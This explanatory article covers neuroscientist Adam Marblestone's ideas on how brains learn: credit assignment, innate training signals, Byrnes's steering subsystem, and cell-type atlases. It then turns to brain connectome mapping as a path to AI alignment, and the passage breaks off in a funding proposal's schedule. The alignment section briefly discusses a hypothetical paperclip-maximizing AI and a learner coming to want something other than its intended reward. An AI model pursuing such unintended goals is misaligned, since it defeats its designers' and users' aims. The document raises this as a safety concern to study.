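# Adam Marblestone's views on neuroscience, AI and Focused Research Organizations

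## Marblestone's career and his 2016 account of how the brain learns

Adam Marblestone is a biophysicist and the co-founder and chief executive of Convergent Research, which sets up Focused Research Organizations. These are time-limited teams that each build one tool, dataset or platform for a whole field of science. He thinks that evolution gave animal brains many specific training signals, that AI researchers have mostly neglected these signals, and that mapping the circuits behind them could help people build AI systems that pursue the aims their makers intend. This view goes back to a 2016 paper he wrote with Greg Wayne of DeepMind and Konrad Kording of Northwestern University.

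Marblestone started in physics, working on quantum information theory with Michel Devoret at Yale, according to CERN's *Marblestone, Adam*. He then took a doctorate in biophysics at Harvard with the geneticist George Church, in 2014 according to Protocol Labs Research's *Adam Marblestone*. His papers there dealt with molecular recording devices and possible ways to map a whole brain, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Adam Marblestone*. At MIT he joined Ed Boyden's laboratory, where he helped start optical connectomics, which traces neural wiring using light microscopes, gene sequencing inside the tissue, and machine learning. He then became chief strategy officer of Kernel, a brain-computer interface company, and by January 2019 he was a research scientist at DeepMind. The Org's *Adam Marblestone* lists his start at Convergent Research as October 2021.

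Two papers from 2020 illustrate Marblestone's work at DeepMind. *Product Kanerva Machines* (Marblestone, Wu and Wayne, 2020) describes a memory for neural networks that compresses what it stores and is split into several small memories. When the system stored images that each held two small shapes, each small memory typically came to reconstruct one shape, though the system hadn't been trained to separate objects. *Gaussian Gated Linear Networks* (Budden, Marblestone and colleagues, 2020) presents networks that learn without backpropagation, the algorithm used to train nearly all modern AI. A central question of the 2016 paper was whether brains can do anything like backpropagation.

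### Some vocabulary

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections, and it learns by changing the weights. Its architecture is the arrangement of units and connections. Its cost function measures the error that learning tries to reduce, and its learning rule turns that error into changes to the weights. Backpropagation computes how much a small change in each weight would change the cost. In supervised learning, a trainer supplies the right answers. Unsupervised learning takes its targets, such as the next frame of a video, from the data itself. In reinforcement learning, the learner gets only a score for what it did and improves by trial and error.

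In a brain, the units are neurons and the weights are the strengths of synapses, the contacts between neurons. A neuron collects input on branching dendrites and sends output from its cell body. The neocortex (here simply "the cortex") is a six-layered sheet of tissue that handles most complex cognition. The hippocampus stores and replays episodes. The basal ganglia, which include the striatum, help select actions and learn from reward. The cerebellum is a quickly trainable controller, best known for its role in movement. The thalamus routes information to and between areas of cortex. The amygdala ties situations to their emotional value. The hypothalamus and brainstem hold drives and reflexes, and they make up most of what the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes calls the steering subsystem. Dopamine is a chemical signal that many neuroscientists interpret as a reward prediction error, the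 difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got.

### The three hypotheses

Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, wrote for two fields that had drifted apart. Neuroscientists had found a great variety of brain areas, cell types and molecules. Machine-learning researchers had got surprisingly far with one principle, which was to choose a cost function and optimize it. The authors thought the two pictures fitted together, and put this as three hypotheses:

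1. The brain optimizes cost functions. Neurons in an area can change their properties so as to get better at whatever the cost function defines as their role.
2. The cost functions differ across brain areas and change over development. One area might reduce errors of movement while another reduces surprise at what the eyes take in.
3. Optimization runs inside specialized structures, such as a hippocampus suited to memory and basal ganglia suited to gating decisions, so learning does not have to invent everything from a blank network.

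The first hypothesis needs a mechanism. A cost function is useless to a brain that cannot work out which of its synapses to blame.

### Credit assignment, with a million weights

Working out the blame is the problem of credit assignment, and simple methods handle it badly. A network with five layers of 500 units, each layer fully connected to the next, has 4 × 500 × 500 = 1,000,000 weights. The most obvious procedure, which the authors call "twiddle", is to nudge one weight, run the network, keep the change if the cost fell or reverse it if not, and go on to the next weight. Updating the whole network once then takes about a million runs, or nearly 28 hours if each run takes a tenth of a second.

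Nudging all the weights at once learns at about the same rate per run as nudging them one at a time. Each run returns one number for a million simultaneous changes, so noise from the other weights hides the effect of any one weight, and averaging out that noise takes enough runs to cancel the saving. Nudging the activity of units instead helps, because a synapse can only affect distant parts of the network through the neuron it feeds. The variance of this method, called node perturbation, grows with the number of units (2,000 above the input layer here) instead of the number of weights.

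Backpropagation avoids the guessing because it uses the wiring. Write $\delta_l$ for the sensitivity of the cost to the input of each unit in layer $l$. Then

$$\delta_l = (W_{l+1}^{T}\,\delta_{l+1}) \odot f'(z_l)$$

where $W_{l+1}$ holds the weights from layer $l$ to the next layer, $f'(z_l)$ is the slope of each unit's response at its current input, and $\odot$ means multiplication unit by unit. The computation starts at the output, where the error is known, and works back. The gradient for any weight is then the $\delta$ of the unit that receives the signal times the activity of the unit that sends it. One forward pass and one backward pass cover all million weights, and for a given example the answer has no sampling noise at all.

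Biologists doubted that the brain could implement this formula. The term $W_{l+1}^{T}$ sends errors backward through the forward weights, but synapses carry signals in one direction, so a brain would need a second set of connections with matching strengths. Each neuron would also have to carry an error separately from its ordinary activity. Francis Crick argued against the idea in 1989, and for a long time many neuroscientists considered the question settled.

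Marblestone and colleagues replied with a list of substitutes that other researchers had proposed. Feedback alignment replaces the matching backward weights with fixed random ones. Surprisingly, this works nearly as well on a variety of tasks, provided the synapses are normalized somewhat and the two pathways roughly agree in sign. It works because the forward weights adapt until the random feedback carries useful information. In Randall O'Reilly's XCAL, the network first settles on its own prediction, then the correct outcome takes over the output units and the activity of the inner layers shifts in response. Each synapse changes based on the difference between its early and late activity, so that the early phase comes to look more like the late one. Geoffrey Hinton had a related idea, that the rate of change of a neuron's firing could encode its error. Kording and Peter König had proposed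 that a neuron with partly separate compartments could keep its activity in one and its error in another.

Marblestone and his co-authors acknowledged that these schemes had limits. Feedback alignment does not explain how neurons represent the error. None of the schemes gives a natural version of backpropagation through time, the standard way of training networks whose activity loops back on itself, though the authors suspected that a good memory might reduce the need for it. They also expected the brain to use several methods, with genetically fixed circuits where little learning is needed and purely local learning rules where those suffice.

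Marblestone's later DeepMind work is an example of the local kind. In the networks of Budden and colleagues, every unit predicts the final target and adjusts only its own weights to improve that prediction, so no error is passed between layers. Each unit stores several sets of weights and uses one of them according to which side of some random planes the input falls on. This lets the whole network learn curved functions even though each unit's learning problem is convex (it has no false minima to get stuck in). Compared with three earlier methods, this one had the lowest error on seven of nine standard regression datasets. Those datasets were small, however, with at most 45,730 examples, and alternatives to backpropagation have struggled at larger scales. According to *Local processors*, a review of October 2026, feedback alignment, target propagation and local learning in spiking networks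 still do not match backpropagation on large image-recognition and language tasks.

### Crude detectors that train better ones

A network with efficient credit assignment still needs something to determine what it learns. Unlabeled experience is plentiful, but a general-purpose learner trained on it won't necessarily learn the particular things an animal needs, in the order it needs them. Faces, for example, matter a great deal to a baby but fill only a small part of what it sees. Marblestone and his coauthors therefore suggested that the genome specifies "bootstrap cost functions", which are simple, approximate signals that direct learning toward the right targets. Such a signal may be much easier for evolution to specify than the finished skill.

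In their face example, an innate circuit responds to two dark dots above a horizontal line. Such a circuit is easy to build with fixed wiring, and newborns do look toward these patterns. The circuit's output then trains an area of cortex to detect faces. Later, error signals from areas concerned with social reward train the same region to distinguish the expressions that matter.

The learner can become more accurate than the crude circuit that trains it. Suppose, for illustration, that the circuit fires a hundred times, eighty times at faces and twenty at electrical sockets and the fronts of cars. The faces share many features that the circuit cannot register, such as hair, skin, a body underneath and a voice, while the false alarms have very little in common. A learner that picks up these regularities will therefore recognize a face in profile and ignore the socket. The 2016 paper's evidence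 for the principle is a 2012 computer model by Shimon Ullman and colleagues, in which a simple detector of things that move other things trained a recognizer of hands. The recognizer used appearance and body position as well as motion, and these ways of recognizing hands improved one another until the result beat all of the starting rules. The model shows that the method can work, but not that infants use it.

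In the duckling example, the first stage of learning produces the cost function for the second. A duckling imprints by storing a template of its parent early in life. The template then generates goals, and pursuing them helps the duckling develop other skills such as foraging. The genome could not contain a description of a particular mother, but it could encode a rule for storing a template of her and a way to use it afterward. Indigo buntings similarly memorize the constellations while still in the nest, long before they need them to migrate.

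### If everything optimizes something

Marblestone and colleagues acknowledge that their first hypothesis, that the brain optimizes, means little if nearly any process counts as optimization. Physicists can describe the laws of motion as minimizing a quantity called action, for example, and evolution as a whole can be described as maximizing fitness.

They answer with a narrower claim in two parts. First, the brain has powerful mechanisms of credit assignment, which let it optimize a global function in a multi-layer network by adjusting each neuron according to its contribution. Second, the brain has mechanisms that specify which cost functions its networks optimize, and evolution has tuned these functions to the animal's way of life. A falling stone has neither kind of mechanism. Both parts of the claim could turn out false, so the hypothesis is no longer empty, but it now depends on mechanisms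 that nobody had observed in 2016.

They proposed several ways to test whether the brain optimizes cost functions. Experimenters could guess a cost function and check whether a trained brain area ends up near its optimum. This is the weakest answer to the objection, because almost any end state can look optimal if the cost function is chosen afterward. A stricter test would track many synapses at once while experimenters altered them. Under gradient descent, their joint changes should mostly reduce the cost, with little circulation. The authors conceded that no one could yet monitor enough synapses. Experimenters could also disturb a circuit and see whether learning returns it to the predicted optimum. Or they could use a brain-computer interface to give the brain a learning problem they had designed, and ultimately impose a chosen cost function by stimulating the connections that carry error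 signals.

### Error signals in the cortex, 2025 and 2026

A group at MIT has now run a brain-computer interface experiment much like the one the authors had in mind. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, picked two intermingled sets of four or five neurons in the retrosplenial cortex of each of six mice. Activity in one set turned a striped pattern on a screen toward a rewarded angle, and activity in the other turned it away. *Nature* published the study in February 2026. In the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*, Francioni explains the design by noting that nobody knows which neurons would have to change to make someone a better pianist. In this experiment, the researchers had set the rule themselves, so they knew which way each chosen neuron's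 activity should change.

They then tested whether the neurons received a single broadcast signal, as dopamine is often taken to be, or a "vectorized" signal tailored to each neuron. A broadcast signal should affect the dendrites of both sets in the same way, while a vectorized signal should affect them in opposite ways. For each burst of activity, the team measured how much stronger or weaker the outer dendrite's response was than expected from the cell body's response. In all six mice, dendritic responses were relatively amplified in the helpful set and relatively damped in the unhelpful set when the error was shrinking, and the pattern reversed when it was growing.

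The effects were modest. Activity in the surrounding network predicted the dendritic deviations in about 20% of 466 neurons, and in those neurons a decoder sorted 61% of events correctly, compared with 50% by chance. Using the deviations across the population, a decoder could distinguish upcoming successes from failures 57% of the time, and afterward could distinguish rewarded from unrewarded trials 63% of the time. When the team used light to activate inhibitory cells that quiet the outer dendrites, the signals vanished and the mice did not learn properly.

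This is the best evidence so far for the first of the two narrower claims, but it doesn't establish that the brain uses backpropagation. The chosen neurons drove the screen directly, so they were in effect the output layer, where credit is easiest to assign. Other neurons whose activity correlated with one set or the other showed the matching pattern, which is encouraging but doesn't show an error passing back through several stages. Unlike the errors in standard backpropagation, the signals tracked whether the error was rising or falling, not its size. The inhibitory cells also reduced the overall rate of activity, so learning may have failed for a broader reason than a missing teaching signal. Francioni and colleagues leave open whether the signals change synapses or are part of ongoing computation.

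A second experiment strengthens that last doubt. In *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026) trained 22 mice to lick one of two spouts on cue. For 20 of them, they then moved both spouts to the right, so that the left one got in the way of the old rightward lick. On trials that called for a right lick, the median share of motor errors rose from 6% to 42%. The mice corrected themselves after some errors but not others, and the outermost dendrites showed distinct extra activity that selectively accompanied the corrections. A pure error signal should have appeared after both kinds of error. The team studied a different area (frontal cortex) and imaged dendrites and cell bodies on alternate days, so it could not compare the two within one event as the MIT group did. Still, the result suggests that activity that looks like a teaching signal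 may partly reflect the animal correcting its movement.

Other results suggest that the brain uses more than one method, as Marblestone and his coauthors expected in 2016. Kornfeld, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An anatomical substrate of credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, mapped wiring in the songbird basal ganglia from two electron-microscope datasets and found that it fits a form of node perturbation, the slower technique of nudging neurons and waiting for a score. Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, recorded up to 90,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice. Most of the changes they saw in mice learning a task for reward also appeared in mice that only saw the same images. Only the mice learning the task had a signal that ramped up in anticipation of reward, and it appeared in the visual areas toward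 the front. Much of the visual cortex thus seems to learn without reward, which a cost function for prediction would explain better than one for reward.

Evidence from humans is less favorable to backpropagation. *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (2026) compares the backward error signals of a leading vision model with brain scans of people looking at pictures, and finds that the two diverge. Scanners cannot resolve single layers of cortex, let alone synapses, so they could easily miss an error signal in the dendrites. The result is evidence against the idea that the brain closely copies that model's backward pass, but much weaker evidence against the looser approximations on the 2016 list.

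Theorists are more confident than the experimental evidence justifies. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, show in a simulation how dedicated error neurons could carry out backpropagation across several areas of cortex. *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (2026) goes further and argues that the "temporal derivative" model is the only sufficient current theory. In this model, synapses learn from changes in activity over time, much as O'Reilly and Hinton had suggested. Companion laboratory work, *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*, presents its results only as a first step in testing whether synapses learn this way.

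Marblestone has not committed to one account of how the cortex learns. In December 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, that nobody knows whether it uses something like backpropagation. He suggested as one option that it runs "crappy versions of backprop" through a few layers. The question seems to matter less to him than it did. In an essay for Asterisk, he writes that modern AI has "substantially mastered" architectures and learning rules, and he looks to neuroscience for the training signals.

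## How innate drives could train a learning brain

Marblestone's current account of the brain's training signals relies on a theory by Steven Byrnes. In most of the 2016 paper's examples, a crude innate circuit trains the cortex. Byrnes also explains how innate circuits could come to respond to things that only the cortex has learned. Marblestone described the theory in his essay for Asterisk and on Patel's podcast.

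### Two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain according to whether each part "learns from scratch". In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, he defines such a part as one whose output at first helps the animal no more often than chance would, and becomes useful only through learning during life. He includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and calls them the learning subsystem. Together they make up more than 90% of the human brain's volume. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem.

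Genes still set the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and the rate at which each area learns, so a brain that learns from scratch is not a blank slate. The steering subsystem can change too, but in small ways. Byrnes's example is a circuit in the hypothalamus that makes a mouse more aggressive the more fights it has won. Such a circuit may need only one adjustable number, while the learning subsystem has billions or trillions.

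In *Two subsystems*, the next part of the same series, Byrnes compares the steering subsystem to "business logic", the code in company software that handles particular real-world rules. One such rule would be "When cold, get goosebumps". Some rules produce behavior directly, and others send training signals to the learning subsystem. If a human brainstem rewards social standing and a squirrel's rewards burying nuts, two similar cortices will learn very different skills.

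Byrnes does not claim to have invented the division, and notes that Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George give similar accounts. He rejects the old idea of a "lizard brain" with newer layers stacked on top, because the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems half a billion years ago.

### From a flinch to the word "spider"

Marblestone uses the example of a researcher who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires, because the feeling seems to have an innate basis even though there were no scientists while the human brain was evolving. Genes also can't wire a shame circuit to the neurons that represent "admired scientist", because learning determines which neurons those are in each brain.

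The same difficulty arises with much simpler reactions. A dark blob expanding above a mouse is often a diving bird. The mouse's visual cortex may learn to represent such blobs, but the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will do so, and therefore cannot connect them to an escape circuit. Byrnes concludes that the steering subsystem needs its own sensory processing. For vision, it has the superior colliculus, a mostly innate midbrain structure that responds to motion, faces and threats.

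That covers blobs but not scientists. Marblestone explained the remaining step to Patel with a spider:

1. Something small and dark moves quickly toward a person's body. The colliculus detects it by fixed rules, the person flinches, and certain neurons in the hypothalamus fire. The flinch also lowers the reward.
2. The cortex has meanwhile learned a concept of spiders from sights, conversations and books, so some of its neurons are active whenever spiders are in view or in mind.
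3. A Thought Assessor receives input from many cortical neurons and learns to predict the flinch signal a moment before it comes. Inputs that improve the prediction stay connected, and the others weaken.
4. Someone later says, "There's a spider on your back." The word activates the spider neurons, and the assessor predicts a flinch although the colliculus has detected nothing.
5. The prediction goes to the steering subsystem, which can trigger the flinch or change the reward in response.

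Patel objected that nobody had ever trained the brain on that sentence. Marblestone answered that the assessor and the innate detector have different inputs. The detector gets little more than shape and movement from the colliculus, while the assessor gets concepts from the cortex. The concept of a spider is active in many situations that look nothing alike.

The simplest learning rule that would do this is

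$$\hat{s}(t)=\sum_i w_i x_i(t), \qquad \Delta w_i=\eta\,[\,s(t+\tau)-\hat{s}(t)\,]\,x_i(t)$$

where $x_i$ is the activity of cortical neuron $i$, $w_i$ is the strength of its connection to the assessor, $\hat{s}$ is the prediction, $s$ is the steering signal that arrives after a short delay $\tau$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Only one layer of connections changes, so the assessor avoids the hard part of credit assignment. Byrnes thinks biological neurons can do this kind of learning easily, whatever the truth about backpropagation.

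But this rule alone would soon erase what the assessor had learned, because people hear about spiders far more often than spiders land on them, and each false alarm would weaken the connection. Byrnes proposes that when the steering subsystem has no evidence of its own, it sends the assessor's prediction back as the training target. The error is then zero, so the connection survives. The assessor learns from outside evidence only when innate circuitry overrides the prediction, for instance because a spider has actually landed on the person.

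Laughter is one of Byrnes's best-developed social examples. He thinks circuits in the hypothalamus trigger it when an animal detects slight danger but is otherwise safe, as in tickling or play fighting. Researchers have found such circuits in tickled rats. An assessor that learned to predict this mix of danger and safety could later respond to a joke, where the danger is only social or verbal.

Shame is harder to explain, because it has no obvious equivalent of the scuttling insect. Marblestone suggests that the steering subsystem has innate rules of thumb for status and friendliness, and that the relevant cortical neurons are those that predict them. This explains how a response could spread from an innate trigger to a scientist, but it doesn't identify the trigger. Marblestone acknowledges in the essay that Byrnes hasn't fully worked out how particular social instincts arise.

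Byrnes expects hundreds or thousands of assessors, including one that predicts how good or bad a thought is overall. On the podcast, Marblestone mostly placed them in the amygdala, but the essay puts them mainly in the extended striatum. The two versions overlap because Byrnes counts part of the amygdala as extended striatum, along with the caudate, putamen and nucleus accumbens.

### Predicting anything from anything

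A Thought Assessor depends on the concepts the cortex supplies. Marblestone raised the possibility with Patel that every area of cortex can learn to predict any subset of its inputs from any other subset. He calls this omnidirectional inference and compared it to the energy-based models favored by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which score how well any combination of variables fits together.

Three on-or-off variables could represent the sight of a spider ($V$), a rustling sound ($A$) and a flinch ($R$). A question about them treats each variable as known, to be predicted, or irrelevant. That gives $3^3=27$ arrangements, but eight contain nothing to predict, leaving 19 questions. With 20 variables there are about 3.5 billion. An omnidirectional system could answer any of them by fixing the known variables and inferring the ones to be predicted.

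A large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. If the order is sight (V), sound (A), flinch (R), the model learns $p(V)$, $p(A\mid V)$ and $p(R\mid V,A)$, so it can predict the flinch directly from the sight and sound. Marblestone gives an example that doesn't suit this front-to-back prediction, a sentence with a gap in the middle, "the quick brown fox blank blank the lazy dog".

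However, a next-token model also defines a joint distribution over all the variables:

$$p(V,A,R)=p(V)\,p(A\mid V)\,p(R\mid V,A)$$

Suppose a spider is in view 10% of the time, and that a rustle occurs 50% of the time when there is a spider and 10% of the time when there isn't. After a rustle, the person flinches 80% of the time if a spider is in view and 20% of the time if not. Given both a rustle and a flinch, the weight is $0.1\times0.5\times0.8=0.04$ for a spider and $0.9\times0.1\times0.2=0.018$ for no spider, so the probability that a spider was in view is $0.04/0.058$, or about 69%.

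The systems therefore differ in which questions they can answer with little computation. The spider question needed only two products, but to fill the gap in the fox sentence exactly, a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have to compare 2.5 billion pairs. A user can often get around this by putting the whole sentence in the prompt and asking for the missing words. Marblestone accepts that language models can learn to do such things, but his point is about what their training equips them to do directly.

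Patel asked why engineers couldn't remove the masks, which hide later tokens during training, and train a model to predict every token from every other, across video, audio and text. "That may be the way," Marblestone replied. He worried that a network trained to fill a blank in the center would not know how to fill one on the left. Choosing the blanks at random would solve much of that problem, because the network would practice on many different blanks. But it would not ensure that the network's predictions were consistent with one another, as predictions computed from a single joint distribution must be.

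His worry comes from how amortized inference works. Full probabilistic inference compares how well many possible causes explain an observation, usually by sampling, which is slow. Amortized inference uses a network trained beforehand to go from an observation to a likely cause in one pass. This is fast, but only for the kinds of question the network was trained on. Marblestone thinks the brain may do some of each. Neurons fire somewhat randomly, which would suit sampling, but perception can take only milliseconds, which leaves little time for it.

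Omnidirectional inference could also produce plans. If the cortex models rewards along with everything else, it can fix the reward at a high value and infer the actions that would produce it. Marblestone thinks simpler trial-and-error learning happens alongside this in the basal ganglia, which choose from a fairly small set of actions.

### What fits in a genome

Marblestone also applies the idea of amortization to evolution. He thinks evolution built up innate behaviors and the rules that generate training signals, and put few solutions directly into the connections of the cortex, although in principle it could have built them in there.

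One argument for this is the genome's small size. Patel put it at 3 gigabytes, about four times too high. The human genome has roughly 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, so it takes two bits to store. That makes 6 billion bits, or about 750 megabytes, and much of that is needed just to keep cells alive.

The genome could not list learned connections one by one in that space. The adult human cerebellum alone has about 50 billion tiny neurons called granule cells, according to Byrnes. Storing a single yes-or-no choice for each would take 6.25 gigabytes, more than eight times the size of the whole genome. Reward rules are much more compact. Patel imagined a thousand lines of Python, which would take 100 kilobytes at 100 characters a line.

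That figure leaves out the detectors. A rule such as "if a spider approaches, flinch" is short only if something else already recognizes spiders, and Marblestone agrees that wiring the steering subsystem's own senses must take a good deal of the genome. Thought Assessors reduce how much the genome must encode, because the genes need only specify the trigger and the learning rule, and the brain learns the later cases from experience.

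The argument is good evidence that the genome doesn't store finished knowledge connection by connection. It is weaker evidence for Marblestone's emphasis on rewards, since a description of layers, wiring and learning rates can be just as short. Patel pointed out that people had used the same fact to argue that evolution found the brain's architecture. Compact genetic rules might also give the cortex useful structure before it learns anything. Byrnes expects evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby to reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch.

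### Counting cell types

A circuit that works without learning needs particular neurons to connect to particular partners. Marblestone thinks genes most likely specify these connections by giving the neurons distinctive receptors and other proteins, which makes them distinct cell types. So if innate rules take up much of the brain's genetic design, the steering subsystem should have many cell types, and the learning subsystem should have fewer types in many copies.

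Neuroscientists once expected the opposite. In 2004 Richard Masland estimated that the cortex might have as many as 1,000 cell types. Several teams later mapped the whole mouse brain by measuring which genes each cell uses. In *A molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas* (2023), Zhang, Pan and colleagues imaged more than 1,100 genes in about 8 million cells. In *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (2023), Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues found a remarkably high diversity of cell types in the midbrain, hindbrain and hypothalamus. They needed a combination of at least three marker genes to identify most of their cell groups.

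In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) use these atlases, which together identified thousands of distinct populations, to compare the number of neurons in each region of the mouse brain with its number of cell types. They describe the relation as a power law, $T=cN^{\alpha}$, where $T$ is the number of types, $N$ the number of neurons and $c$ a constant. Types increase more slowly than neurons in the learning subsystem, where $\alpha$ is below one, and faster in the steering subsystem, where it is above one. As an illustration, a region with a hundred times as many neurons would have ten times as many types if $\alpha$ were 0.5, and about 250 times as many if it were 1.2.

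The basic contrast fits Marblestone's prediction well. The exponents are less certain because they depend on where anatomists draw the borders of regions and how finely they divide cells into types. Comparing regions within one species also isn't enough to show how either subsystem grew over evolution. Biologists don't yet have equally detailed maps of the human brain. The Scientist's *A New Cell Atlas Helps Researchers Navigate the Developing Brain* lists whole-brain atlases of humans and other primates among the mappers' remaining goals.

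A larger problem is that the many cell types could be needed for complex reflexes rather than complex rewards. Chen and Macosko give the example of swallowing, in which a brainstem circuit has to activate dozens of head muscles in sequence while adjusting to breathing and to what is in the mouth and stomach. They count hundreds of such built-in behaviors. A brainstem that ran all of them would need many specialized cells even if it sent the cortex only one simple reward.

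Some evidence ties particular cells to motives. Chen and Macosko cite experiments in which stimulating specific groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, itch, nausea or a state like social isolation. In people, stimulation in the midbrain and hypothalamus has produced despair, extreme generosity and shame. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, whose work Marblestone cites, identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company. These results show that the steering subsystem contains varied drives, but they cover only a small part of its thousands of cell types.

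The 2026 analysis is not an independent test of the theory. Chen and Macosko took the terms "learning subsystem" and "steering subsystem" from Byrnes, credit him with inspiring the concept, and thank Marblestone for helpful conversations. Marblestone had cited Chen's earlier atlas work in support of Byrnes. The cell counts do not depend on the theory, but the claim that they reflect a complex reward function is still an interpretation.

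### Flies and songbirds

Fruit flies provide more direct evidence of separate training signals. Marblestone writes in the essay that a fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, each signaling to a different compartment of the mushroom body, a center for learning associations. One compartment might learn which smells predict food while another learns which predict harm. Byrnes adds that smell signals also go to a second structure, the lateral horn. His theory similarly requires sensory signals to reach both the learned and the innate side. The fly shows that a brain can train many small predictors with separate signals, but not that mammals have hundreds of them or that they extend innate reactions to abstract concepts.

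Songbirds show that a reward can depend on something the animal has learned. A young bird memorizes an adult's song and then practices thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond according to whether a note came out closer to or further from the remembered song. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. The reward therefore depends on the social setting and on how the sound compares with a memory, not on the sound alone.

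Marblestone interprets the circuit that makes the comparison as something like a Thought Assessor, but the match is only partial. A Thought Assessor learns by predicting an innate signal, while the bird stores a copy of a tutor's song, which is closer to the duckling imprinting described in the 2016 paper. The finding supports the broad claim that brains build rewards from learned material, but not Byrnes's specific mechanism.

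### Doubts about the vocabulary and the cortex

György Buzsáki, a neuroscientist who studies brain rhythms, would object to the terms of this discussion. Summarizing Buzsáki's book *The Brain from the Inside Out* for Patel, Marblestone said Buzsáki thinks that the concepts of psychology and AI are inventions that may not correspond to anything the brain does, and that researchers should start from the brain and develop a new vocabulary. On this view, a search for "reward functions" could succeed simply because researchers apply that label to whatever they find.

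Marblestone thinks part of neuroscience should work as Buzsáki recommends, for example by simulating a worm or a young zebrafish from its wiring and molecules without assuming what the circuits are for. But he expects the AI vocabulary to be useful. Image-recognition networks predict activity in the visual system better than the alternatives he knows of, and dopamine neurons behave much like the prediction error in a learning method that Richard Sutton developed separately for computers. These successes concern vision and simple reward, so they don't show whether AI terms also fit social instincts.

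The other doubt is whether the cortex has stayed as uniform as the theory suggests. Chen and Macosko argue that human ancestors evolved a larger cortex mainly by making more copies of existing cell types, and that the cortex doubled in size relative to the chimpanzee's in about 6 million years. But Byrnes notes that parts of the primate visual cortex have more than the usual six layers. Patel also raised Suzana Herculano-Houzel's finding that primates gain neurons more efficiently than rodents do as their brains get heavier, which could mean that the cortex became easier to scale up.

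"Maybe, maybe," Marblestone answered, allowing that changes in folding or in the neurons themselves might have helped, and that the human learning subsystem may be special in some way. He leans toward the view that earlier mammals already had the potential, and that humans expanded it and connected it more fully to their social instincts. This is more cautious than the podcast's subtitle, which locates the brain's "secret sauce" in its reward functions and "not its architecture".

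## Brain maps and brain data as a route to AI alignment

If innate training signals gave people their social motives, as Byrnes and Marblestone think, engineers might learn from those signals how to give an AI good motives. Marblestone sees this as a contribution to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their designers and users intend. The argument has four premises:

1. Future general AI will learn much as the brain does, by building a model of the world and using it to pursue rewards.
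2. The design of those rewards will largely determine what the AI wants.
3. Human social instincts come from circuits in the steering subsystem.
4. Researchers can map those circuits, and learn enough from the maps, in time to influence how engineers design rewards.

The first three come largely from Byrnes. Marblestone's own work is mostly on the fourth.

### How well the premises hold up

Byrnes doubts that large language models will reach general intelligence. He expects researchers to converge on systems that learn continually and predict the results of their actions before acting, similar to what Yann LeCun proposes. Marblestone finds this plausible, but he concedes in Asterisk that large enough language models might not need either ability. In that case, he writes, Byrnes's model "doesn't have much to tell us about AI safety."

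That concession may go too far. Developers already reward language models for solving math problems or passing software tests, so reward design matters even if AI never comes to resemble a brain. Marblestone told Patel that this training is a crude kind of reinforcement learning because it lacks a value function (a learned estimate of the long-run reward an action will bring).

On the second premise, Patel asked how different from people an intelligent machine could be. Marblestone thinks someone could probably build the "paperclip maximizer" of a standard thought experiment, a powerful AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would need some drives that promote learning, such as curiosity, but he called the list "pretty minimal". The list might be even shorter for a system that starts out as a language model, since language models learned language without the eye contact and social interest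 that babies depend on. This weakens the case for studying human drives to make AI more capable but strengthens the case for studying them for safety, because engineers could build a very capable system without having to make it kind.

But rewards may not determine motives as closely as the premise requires. A learner can come to want something that merely accompanied the reward, and a language model learns a great deal from text before it receives any rewards.

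The third premise has good support for simple social behavior. Besides the loneliness circuits that Dulac's laboratory found, David Anderson's group at Caltech identified a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that combines an animal's internal drive with social contact to control mating. Nobody has shown that fairness or honesty toward strangers comes from circuits like these, and upbringing and culture clearly shape both. Human drives also include aggression and the pursuit of status, so engineers would have to determine which drives to leave out and whether the others still work without them.

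Marblestone himself raises a serious objection to the fourth premise. He writes that even a perfect account of how the human brain is steered might not apply to an artificial superintelligence. Human instincts evolved among people of roughly similar abilities, so they may not restrain a mind far more capable than everyone around it. The rest of the fourth premise depends on what brain maps cost, what they reveal and when they become available.

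### Five brains for $150 million

In August 2025, Marblestone and Andrew Payne proposed a Comparative Brain Connectome Initiative in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. A connectome is a map of a brain's neurons and the connections between them. Payne leads E11 Bio, a Focused Research Organization that Convergent Research set up to make brain mapping cheaper. Marblestone and Payne asked Congress to give the National Science Foundation an extra $30 million a year for five years. About $50 million of the total would go to microscopes, robots and data storage, and $100 million to staff, supplies and computing.

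The money would pay for five brains from four species. Two would come from laboratory mice, one male and one female, and the others from a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Prairie voles form monogamous bonds, in extreme contrast to mice. Tree shrews are closer to primates and highly territorial. Naked mole-rats live in colonies somewhat like those of ants, and their unusual cooperation might reveal a different solution to reward design. Comparing the brains should show which circuits are common to mammals and keep researchers from generalizing from the peculiarities of one animal.

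The schedule is ambitious:

- **Year 1:** install the microscopes, validate the preparation of samples, and release images of about 10 cubic millimeters of brain.
- **Year 2:** finish the male mouse, with every major neurotransmitter and cell type marked.
- **Year 3:** label the reward circuits and release an online viewer that any AI laboratory can search.
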